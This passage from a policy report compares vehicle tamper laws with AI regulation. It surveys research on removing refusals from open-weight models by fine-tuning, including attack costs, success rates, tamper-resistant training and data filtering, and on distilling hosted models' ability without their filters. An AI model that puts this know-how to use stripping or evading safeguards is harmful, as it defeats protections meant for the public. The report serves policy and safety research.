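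The wide range of estimated lives saved shows that the uncertainty was real. The main safety objection was that cars would collide with slower trucks. Ontario's collision records gave it little support, but they don't fully answer it for the United States, because Ontario caps trucks just above its usual motorway limit, while some American motorways allow 80 mph or more, well above any of the proposed caps.

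The American Trucking Associations, which represents many large companies, supported limiters under certain conditions, while the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small operators, strongly opposed them. Many large fleets already limited their trucks to save fuel, so a mandate would have cost them little and taken away their smaller competitors' speed advantage.

### What makes a limit politically fragile

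| Limit | When people notice it | Who has to accept it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US seat-belt interlock | Every time they start the car | Nearly all buyers of new cars | Banned in 1974 |
| US power cuts for AdBlue faults | After a fault or an empty tank | Operators of diesel vehicles | EPA proposed ending them in 2026 |
| US truck speed limiter | On fast roads | Hauliers and drivers | Withdrawn in 2025, before taking effect |
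| EU truck speed limiter | On fast roads | Hauliers and drivers | In force since 1994 |
| US catalytic converter | Rarely | Nearly all car buyers | In wide use since 1975 |
| US alcohol interlock | Every time they start the car | Some convicted drink-drivers | In wide use since the 1990s |

A limit can survive even if it annoys people every day. European truck drivers have lived with speed limiters for three decades, and alcohol interlocks have survived despite being more of a nuisance than the seat-belt interlock was. But alcohol interlocks apply to a small group that gets little public sympathy, while the seat-belt interlock annoyed millions of law-abiding voters at once.

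A large number of affected voters isn't enough to end a limit either, since nearly every American car buyer also had to accept a catalytic converter, which most drivers rarely noticed. False alarms may matter more than either factor alone. Both the seat-belt interlock and the AdBlue power cuts sometimes stopped people who had complied, which gave even owners who supported the limit's purpose a reason to oppose it.

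A limit that protects other people is better justified, but it doesn't necessarily have strong political support. Opponents of the seat-belt interlock could argue that they were risking only themselves, which truck owners can't say about exhaust. But someone whose asthma gets worse can't tell which truck was responsible, while a driver stranded by an emissions limit knows the cause and is therefore more likely to complain to a senator.

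Six well-known cases can't show how much each factor matters. The two truck speed limiters are the most useful to compare because they restrict the same kind of vehicle in a similar way. One difference is that the American proposal never took effect, so nobody had to adjust when it was withdrawn, whereas European hauliers have planned their schedules around limiters for decades. A European haulier who wants the limit abolished also has to consider that every competitor's trucks would become faster.

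## What AI law would require, and whom it would bind

EU law sets a top speed for trucks and requires a device that enforces it. No AI law in force in the EU, California or New York sets a comparable general cap on what a model can do. These laws require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but mostly let them choose the safeguards. Several members of Congress want the federal government to be able to block dangerous models. Nearly all these duties, existing and proposed, fall on the company that develops a model rather than on people who alter it later.

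### What is law, and what developers choose

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. The state is still working out how to implement it, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The law identifies frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, by the computing power used to train them. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine them if they don't follow it. They set their own limits in the framework and can change them by publishing a revised version with their reasons.

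New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that both state laws use a revenue threshold only to identify "large" frontier developers, so a small company that trains a frontier model still has some duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks.

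California had earlier considered a bill, SB 1047 (2024), that was closer to a mandated limiter. It would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down fully, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. The governor vetoed it, and state legislators then turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over the bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

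Developers therefore largely choose for themselves whether to train models to refuse requests, add outside filters or keep weights private. Some also use contracts to protect their safeguards. Meta's use policy for its Llama 3.2 models forbids users to remove safety measures, but a breach is a contractual matter between Meta and the user. Other developers, including China's DeepSeek, have released models under licences that allow almost any change.

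The US government already exerts some control without a statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in the Transformer newsletter article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that one of the new bills would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice of approving advanced models before release. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later administration could drop such policies without asking Congress, much as the Justice Department dropped its criminal cases over defeat devices.

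### Three bills in Congress

All three leading proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test models | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
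| MONITOR Act | Announced on 3 December | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a speed limiter. Under it, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. These limits would apply to the developer's work, so they would not slow down or weaken a model that someone had already downloaded.

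Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Its sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the draft "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The other two bills would also leave stronger state laws in place.

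Other members of Congress have proposed stricter limits. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Violators would pay at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Senator Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Senator Kennedy proposed an AI "kill switch". In September, senators expected none of these bills to advance soon (Stanciuc, The Next Web, 2026).

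AI companies are also trying to shape the law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

### An altered model under the FRONTIER Act

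The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a law aimed at developers would treat a model that someone else has altered. Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it with Democrat Lori Trahan and four others, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it went to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill would have overridden some new state laws, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation.

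The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers would have to publish a report before releasing a model and notify the government of serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. Developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued.

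Many downloadable models may fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. A common estimate of training effort is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. The bill would not cover such a model, with or without its safeguards. Regulators could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

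For models above the threshold, the bill treats releasing the weights as a "substantial modification" if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. The developer would have to publish a report on the change, including the results of any risk assessment, by the time it releases the weights. Officials would write rules on what else counts as substantial, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). These requirements could make a company think harder before releasing weights, but they put no duty on the people who download them.

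It is less clear whether someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model would become a "frontier developer". The definition counts the operations used in both the original training and later fine-tuning. Read broadly, it could cover a hobbyist who does a little fine-tuning on a model that was already above the threshold. The hobbyist would then have to publish a report or risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. That result seems unlikely to be intended, given the bill's emphasis on company size. Even on that reading, the hobbyist could lawfully remove the safeguards by publishing an accurate report.

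The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order against a model would also apply to models made by changing that model's weights, including by fine-tuning.

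But such an order would bind only the developer, related companies, their successors and anyone who knowingly "acts in concert or participation" with them. A company that helped the developer distribute the model after learning of the order would probably be bound. A stranger who had downloaded the weights months earlier and independently shared an altered copy probably would not be, even if the order covered the altered model. Even an order that did bind that person could not recall copies already on other people's computers.

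Hashim and colleagues mention no duty in any of the three proposals for people who alter a released model, though their comparison is short. Under the SAFE AI Act, developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Trahan's separate CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Both bills raise the question of who should pay if a model causes harm after a stranger has removed its safeguards. Making the developer pay would give it a reason to build safeguards that are hard to remove, or to stop releasing weights. If only the stranger is liable, the victim may have to sue an anonymous person with little money.

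SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for much of this. The developer's duty to take reasonable care would have covered altered versions of its model, unless someone had fine-tuned the model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. That person would then have become responsible for the new model.

### Europe's one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, to document how the model works. The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. They may lead a provider to add safeguards, but the Act doesn't prescribe particular ones.

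Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider has to cover only its own changes in ordinary documentation.

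Removing safeguards takes far too little computing power to meet this test. The model above was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the whole model takes about as much computing power per token as the original training, so a modifier would reach a third of the original computing power after about 10 trillion tokens. If removing the safeguards took 10,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each, the modifier would need 10 million tokens, one millionth of the amount that would trigger the duties. Going through the examples ten times would still use only 1/100,000 of that amount.

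The Commission could argue that removing safeguards increases systemic risk enough to make someone a provider anyway. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. But the Commission would have to explain why it was departing from its own figure, and the modifier could reply that the change added no new capability, since the original model already contained the dangerous knowledge. The Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who posts an altered copy without a business purpose may fall outside it.

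Computing power is a reasonable measure of whether someone has built a substantially new model. Using it spares a small company that adapts a model for customer service the paperwork required of a large developer. But it is a poor measure of tampering. If vehicle law used the same test, an owner could remove a truck's catalytic converter without penalty unless the job cost a third as much as building the truck.

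### Whom vehicle law binds and AI law does not

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 contains a general ban on removing a model's safeguards or sharing the altered copy. Narrower laws may still apply. Fraud and building a weapon are crimes whether or not the offender used an altered model. American copyright law forbids breaking technical locks that control access to protected works, but a trained refusal may not count as one. US state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year, so one of them may contain a narrower ban.

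Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create sexual images of children. The offence covers people who alter or keep a model as well as its developer, but it applies to only one purpose, which is almost universally condemned.

| Party | Vehicle law | AI law and the US proposals |
|---|---|---|
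| Maker | Must fit the limiter and, under Euro 7, protect it against tampering | Must assess and report risks; under the US proposals, the government could block a release |
| Person who removes the limit | Breaks US law if they knowingly remove an exhaust control | In the EU, provider duties above the one-third guideline |
| Seller or distributor | May not sell defeat devices in the US or devices that defeat truck limiters in Ontario | No general ban on sharing an altered model |
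| Owner or user | May not drive a truck without a working limiter in Ontario | Mainly ordinary criminal law on what the user does |

Vehicle owners' duties also depend on a legal requirement that the vehicle have the safeguard in the first place, and AI law mostly lacks such requirements. Removing a truck's speed limiter defeats a legal requirement, but no comparable law requires every open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers often publish a "base" version without refusal training alongside a version with it. If publishing the base version is legal, it would be odd to punish someone for turning the trained version back into something similar. Legislators would first have to decide which safeguards a released model must have, and they could do so through the SAFE AI Act's binding standards.

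### Should users and hosting sites have duties?

The main argument for extending duties beyond developers is that a developer loses control of a model once people have downloaded it. If an altered model is dangerous, a law that binds only the original developer gives nobody a duty to stop using or sharing it. Canada's emission standards for trucks leave a similar gap.

Hosting sites, like sellers of defeat devices, are easier to regulate than users because there are far fewer of them. Removing one popular copy could prevent thousands of downloads. Sites can also track who uploaded a file and how many people downloaded it. A rule for users would be hard to enforce without searching private computers, though prosecutors could still use it to add a charge against someone caught for another crime.

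Current law gives hosting sites little reason to act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's site is the model's provider, and the site is not. The EU's Digital Services Act can make a host liable for illegal content if the host knows about it and does not act quickly. But removing a model's safeguards doesn't by itself make the altered copy illegal, so this rule doesn't normally require the site to take it down. In the United States, websites have broad protection from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear how far that protection covers model weights.

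The case against a broad duty is also strong. Researchers remove safeguards to test them, and some users do it because a model refuses harmless medical or legal questions. Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose can weaken safeguards by accident. A rule that ignored intent, like the EU's earlier definition of truck tampering, would make offenders of people who did not know they had weakened a safeguard. The US Clean Air Act's "knowingly" standard would exempt them, but prosecutors would then have to prove what the person knew.

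Checking every upload would also be difficult. Hugging Face, the best-known hosting site, holds more than a million models, and someone would have to run and test each one to see how it answers dangerous questions, because the file alone doesn't show this. A large company might afford the testing, but a small site or a university might stop hosting models instead. In the United States, a ban on publishing weights could also face a free-speech challenge, since courts have treated some computer code as protected speech.

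A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require hosts to remove an altered copy only after a regulator had identified it and found that it posed a catastrophic risk, with an exception for controlled research. Hosts would not have to test every upload, and most users would be unaffected. The rule would reduce casual downloads more than determined ones, because files can move to foreign sites or pass directly between users. Dutch officials found a similar problem with fatbikes, which buyers can order from abroad. The rule would help less if many people can remove the safeguards themselves, because each of them could make a new altered copy from the original.

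## Experiments on removing safeguards from downloadable AI models

An AI model's weights are numbers that training adjusts until the model gives the kind of answers its developer wants. Fine-tuning continues the training with different examples, and the weights shift to fit those instead. The law puts few duties on people who alter a downloaded model, so the main obstacle is the time, money and data fine-tuning takes.

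Filters outside the model don't bind downloaders, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, so researchers have tested three kinds of safeguard that sit in the weights themselves:

- Trained refusal leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and teaches it to decline certain requests.
- Tamper-resistant training tries to shape the weights so that later fine-tuning fails to bring back what the developer suppressed.
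- Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of the original training, so that the model never learns it.

### Refusals come off every model tested

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove refusals from 21 downloadable models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used nine kinds of tampering and tested 40 variations of each on every model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a specific and convincing answer. They counted an altered model only if it kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. This rule excluded models that had lost most of their ability along with their refusals, including one whose score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

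The team succeeded in removing safeguards from all 21 models. After the most effective attack, even the most resistant model scored above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7–8 billion parameters scored 0.86–0.90. Some models had weak safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.64 before it was altered.

Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on only 64 examples. The earlier calculation for the EU's one-third guideline assumed 10,000 examples, so it may have overstated the necessary computing power by a factor of more than 100. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), removing safeguards usually takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing.

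Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, though much less than malicious fine-tuning did. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training makes fairly shallow changes to a model and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, and developers find that knowledge hard to remove afterwards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

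### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much harm an altered version could do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. Further training cut the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% without reducing its general ability.

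The team then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It improved a lot in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat o3, one of OpenAI's strongest hosted models at the time, by one point on one internal biology test and did worse on the others. The two models scored about the same on average on four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

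OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the altered model stayed below the company's "High" risk level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI could therefore justify the release by the model's limited capability, even though its refusals had failed completely. That argument weakens as downloadable models improve, and Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" level.

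OpenAI had an interest in a result that allowed the release. Its comparison with rival open models is also uneven, because its team did not give them the same extra training. But most developers had published much less. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence in 2025 that leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models with the safeguards removed. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats such tests as necessary before release.

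### Training a model to resist later training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method that seemed to make a model's limits last. The team first trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to withhold knowledge related to weapons. They then repeatedly simulated short fine-tuning attacks on it, each time adjusting the weights to make the attack less successful.

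To test it, they attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 training steps. In each step, the computer processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions the models answered correctly, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Restricted subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attacks | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
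|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

With earlier methods of removing knowledge, the biosecurity score had climbed back above 60% on average, so TAR's 35.2% looked like a breakthrough. But TAR also lowered scores in other subjects by about 11 percentage points, and it was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 73% for the ordinary model.

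The average result across many attacks understates the danger, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result. If a single attempt has a 30% chance of success, five attempts have an 83% chance.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, confirmed this weakness. They ran three of the original attacks five times each, shuffling the training examples differently each time. The best run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. Small changes to the training set-up made the attacks succeed more consistently. A second safeguard method, RepNoise, also failed when the team repeated its developers' own tests.

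The first public TAR model still contained much of the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format, it answered more than 45% correctly without any attack. TAR's developers released a corrected version, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 5% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74% for the original Llama model.

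Qi and colleagues tested the TAR paper's claim that its safeguard resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version of the paper, which cites their re-test, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a safeguard can withstand, as makers of safes do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

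Two years later, Hossain and colleagues found little improvement. They applied seven defences of this type, including TAR, to three models, and none withstood full-strength attacks. Some helped against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. On one model, one defence cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such training might therefore help people avoid weakening a model by accident, even if it does little to stop deliberate attacks.

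### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Data filtering has held up better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8–9% of the total. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects but far worse on questions about biological threats.

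The team then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The attacks took about 17 hours on two advanced AI chips. By the team's measure, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining.

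Even so, 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the original training, or about one six-hundredth of the amount that would trigger the EU's one-third guideline. O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is a weak barrier, because someone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good data to be harder to get. The questions and texts used in their tests cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

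Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the 10,000-step attack as enough to restore the lost performance and estimate that it would cost less than $100. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. The estimates may differ because Maiwald and colleagues take the 17 hours to cover four attacks, while a single 17-hour attack would cost about $170 at their prices. Neither estimate includes the cost of collecting the data.

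In some fields, owners may have no trouble getting the data they need to restore a removed capability. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models to predict protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the largest model clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. But the removed sequences came from a public database, and fine-tuning on them restored its performance for $47–79 of computing.

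Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a later safeguard that disrupts how the model processes harmful material prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tried. They note that a person who can find the right document may gain little from a model that repeats it, though a capable model might help more by explaining the document or linking it to others.

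Filtering training data works better for removing specific facts than for preventing general behaviour. Models trained on text without toxic material can still produce toxic answers, probably because insulting someone doesn't take rare knowledge. Mild filtering may also achieve little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without that reduction.

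### Stronger filters and larger models

Two studies from 2026 made missing knowledge harder to restore. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens as it did after RMU, a standard method of removing knowledge after pretraining. When whole documents were filtered, restoring it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had found over safeguards added after pretraining.

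Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using some of the removed documents to adjust the weights at regular intervals during pretraining, making the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained without any filter.

| Parameters | Filtering whole documents | The same, then RMU | Filtering words and phrases | Filtering whole documents, with suppression |
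|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression raised the requirement threefold for the smallest model and twentyfold for the largest, with little damage to general ability. The increase with model size is encouraging, but the absolute amounts are tiny. At six operations per parameter per token, the hardest case in the table needs less than a minute on one Nvidia H100 chip. That is about four cents at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, excluding the cost of finding the right settings. These are small models with little medical knowledge to recover, so the price would be higher for a model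 that could do real harm. When the attack ended, the largest suppressed model also did worse on medical questions than the one that was only filtered, even though it had caught up at predicting medical papers well before then.

Nobody knows how the cost would grow for the largest downloadable models, which have hundreds of times more parameters than the models tested. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model had 4.6 times as many parameters as their second largest, and restoring its performance took three to six times as much computing. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the filter in a trillion-parameter model would cost about $16,000–26,000. That would deter most hobbyists, but not a company or a well-funded criminal group. This estimate extrapolates the trend more than 300-fold and applies it to a different kind of model, so it could be far too high or far too low.

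### How many altered models are there?

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that 11,598 (about 1.7%) of more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face were "uncensored", meaning they had lost their safeguards. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had marked only 17% of the uncensored models as not suitable for all audiences.

This is the closest thing to a tampering rate for AI models, but it counts published files rather than copies in use. Similarly, one could not work out how many diesel pickups had a delete tune by counting the different tunes on sale. Any number of people can use a single altered model without the skill needed to make it.

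Downloads are a closer measure of use. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The ten most popular had at least 2.5 million each, so a typical one had far fewer than the average. *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns that automated systems and repeated downloads inflate the figures. It also notes that a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers counts only once. The number of people who use altered models could be well below 179 million, but the download figures don't show how far below.

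Modification is not by itself a sign of tampering. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models and a further 16% to models given more pretraining.

A newer count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), identified 3,471 original altered models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models, which run more easily on ordinary computers. The company searched for telltale words in several languages and had an AI model sort the results, so it will have missed altered models with names that don't suggest the change.

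The number of altered models published each month rose sharply when removing safeguards became easier. Until late 2025, removal took some knowledge of how language models work inside, and people published about 89 original altered models a month. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command. Over the next four and a half months, people published an average of 338 a month, and more than half of the new models in early 2026 were made with that tool. The number of people or groups who had published at least one rose from about 640 to more than 1,055.

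The copies make altered models hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes an original, other accounts and other sites may still hold it in several formats. This is a reasonable inference, because 10a Labs counted the copies but did not measure what happens after a deletion. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so action against a few accounts could reduce the supply for a while. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face.

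10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend altered models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, such as those built for fraud or writing malware. The rest, including many general chatbots, could be used lawfully or harmfully. New applications became much more common from mid-2025, months before the removal tool appeared, as a popular service made altered models easier to install. Easy distribution seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of altered models available.

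### When the provider keeps the weights

If a user's prompts get past a hosted model's refusals, the provider can close the account and fix the weakness for every user at once. A developer who has published the weights can release a better version but can't recall the old one.

Hosting protects the weights less well when the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researchers who used such a service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model. It argues that restricting open weights therefore doesn't fix the more fundamental weakness. The evidence shows that hosting alone isn't enough, but *MAIAM* points out that the provider can inspect the training examples, test the altered model, and withdraw it or stop offering fine-tuning. Inspection is imperfect, and Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that hide harmful training data among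 harmless examples. Even if an attack succeeds, the altered model stays on the provider's computers.

Filtering may even work better for hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dangerous knowledge and then let trusted users connect it to a restricted library. The filtered model's ability to use documents it is given would be an advantage here, because the provider would decide who gets them.

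### Copying the ability without the limit

Distillation can get around the provider's control of the weights. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. An outsider can do the same with a hosted model's answers and control the student's weights. The student does not include the filters that run on the provider's computers. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) describes the problem as "capability is more portable than control".

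*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested whether student models inherit a hidden rule from their teacher models. The teachers were trained to refuse whenever a certain trigger appeared, and they did so almost perfectly. Student models trained only on the teachers' written output picked up some of their performance on standard tests but little of the triggered refusal. Students that also saw the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token inherited much more of the refusal behavior. Customers of a hosted model mostly see only its text, so a student model trained by an outsider would probably not inherit such a rule.

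Ordinary refusals are more common than a secret trigger, so they could transfer more easily if the outsider's questions include dangerous ones. But copying safe answers can also make a student model less safe, as happened in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). The researchers tried to make the students safer by training them on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the attempts to trick it.

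Distillation is limited because a teacher model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon gives the student model no explanation to copy. The student can still gain general skill in reasoning, programming or biology, but its owner has to find the dangerous details elsewhere. Providers can also watch for customers who send huge numbers of systematic questions, though an outsider can spread the questions over many accounts.

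## Robots, drones, chips and 3D printers

The limits in drones, graphics cards and robots are mostly software, and owners can often download a way around them. The maker usually writes that software and can change it after the sale, either to add a limit to machines people already own or to remove one for every owner at once. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, did both within ten years.

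### DJI's no-fly zones

In 2015 DJI introduced geofencing software to keep its drones out of restricted airspace. The drone compared its GPS position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the pilot near a restricted area and would not enter it (Fortune, 2015). DJI made the update compulsory for owners in the United States and Europe, but no law required DJI to supply it.

Some of the people who wanted DJI's limit on where its drones could fly removed had good reasons. A surveyor with official permission to work near an airport, for example, still had to ask DJI to unlock the zone. Others wanted to fly where the law forbade it. The software relied on a position signal and a stored map, so some owners blocked or falsified the signal, and others installed altered software that ignored the map. DJI closed some of these gaps with updates, which gave owners who had found a workaround a reason not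 to install them.

DJI itself eventually removed the limit. From 13 January 2025 its American apps showed the official map of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", according to DJI (2025). Pilots can dismiss the warning and keep flying. heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones* reports that the company had begun the same change in Britain, Belgium, France and Germany a year earlier.

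Brendan Schulman, a former DJI policy executive, criticised DJI's decision to drop geofencing in the US. He pointed out that it came almost exactly ten years after a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn, according to NTD's *Chinese Dronemaker DJI Drops Geofencing Function in US*. But the old system had not prevented every dangerous flight. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) mentions a DJI drone that hit a firefighting aircraft. The collision was near Los Angeles on 9 January, four days before the US change. We can't tell from one accident how many others the software had prevented.

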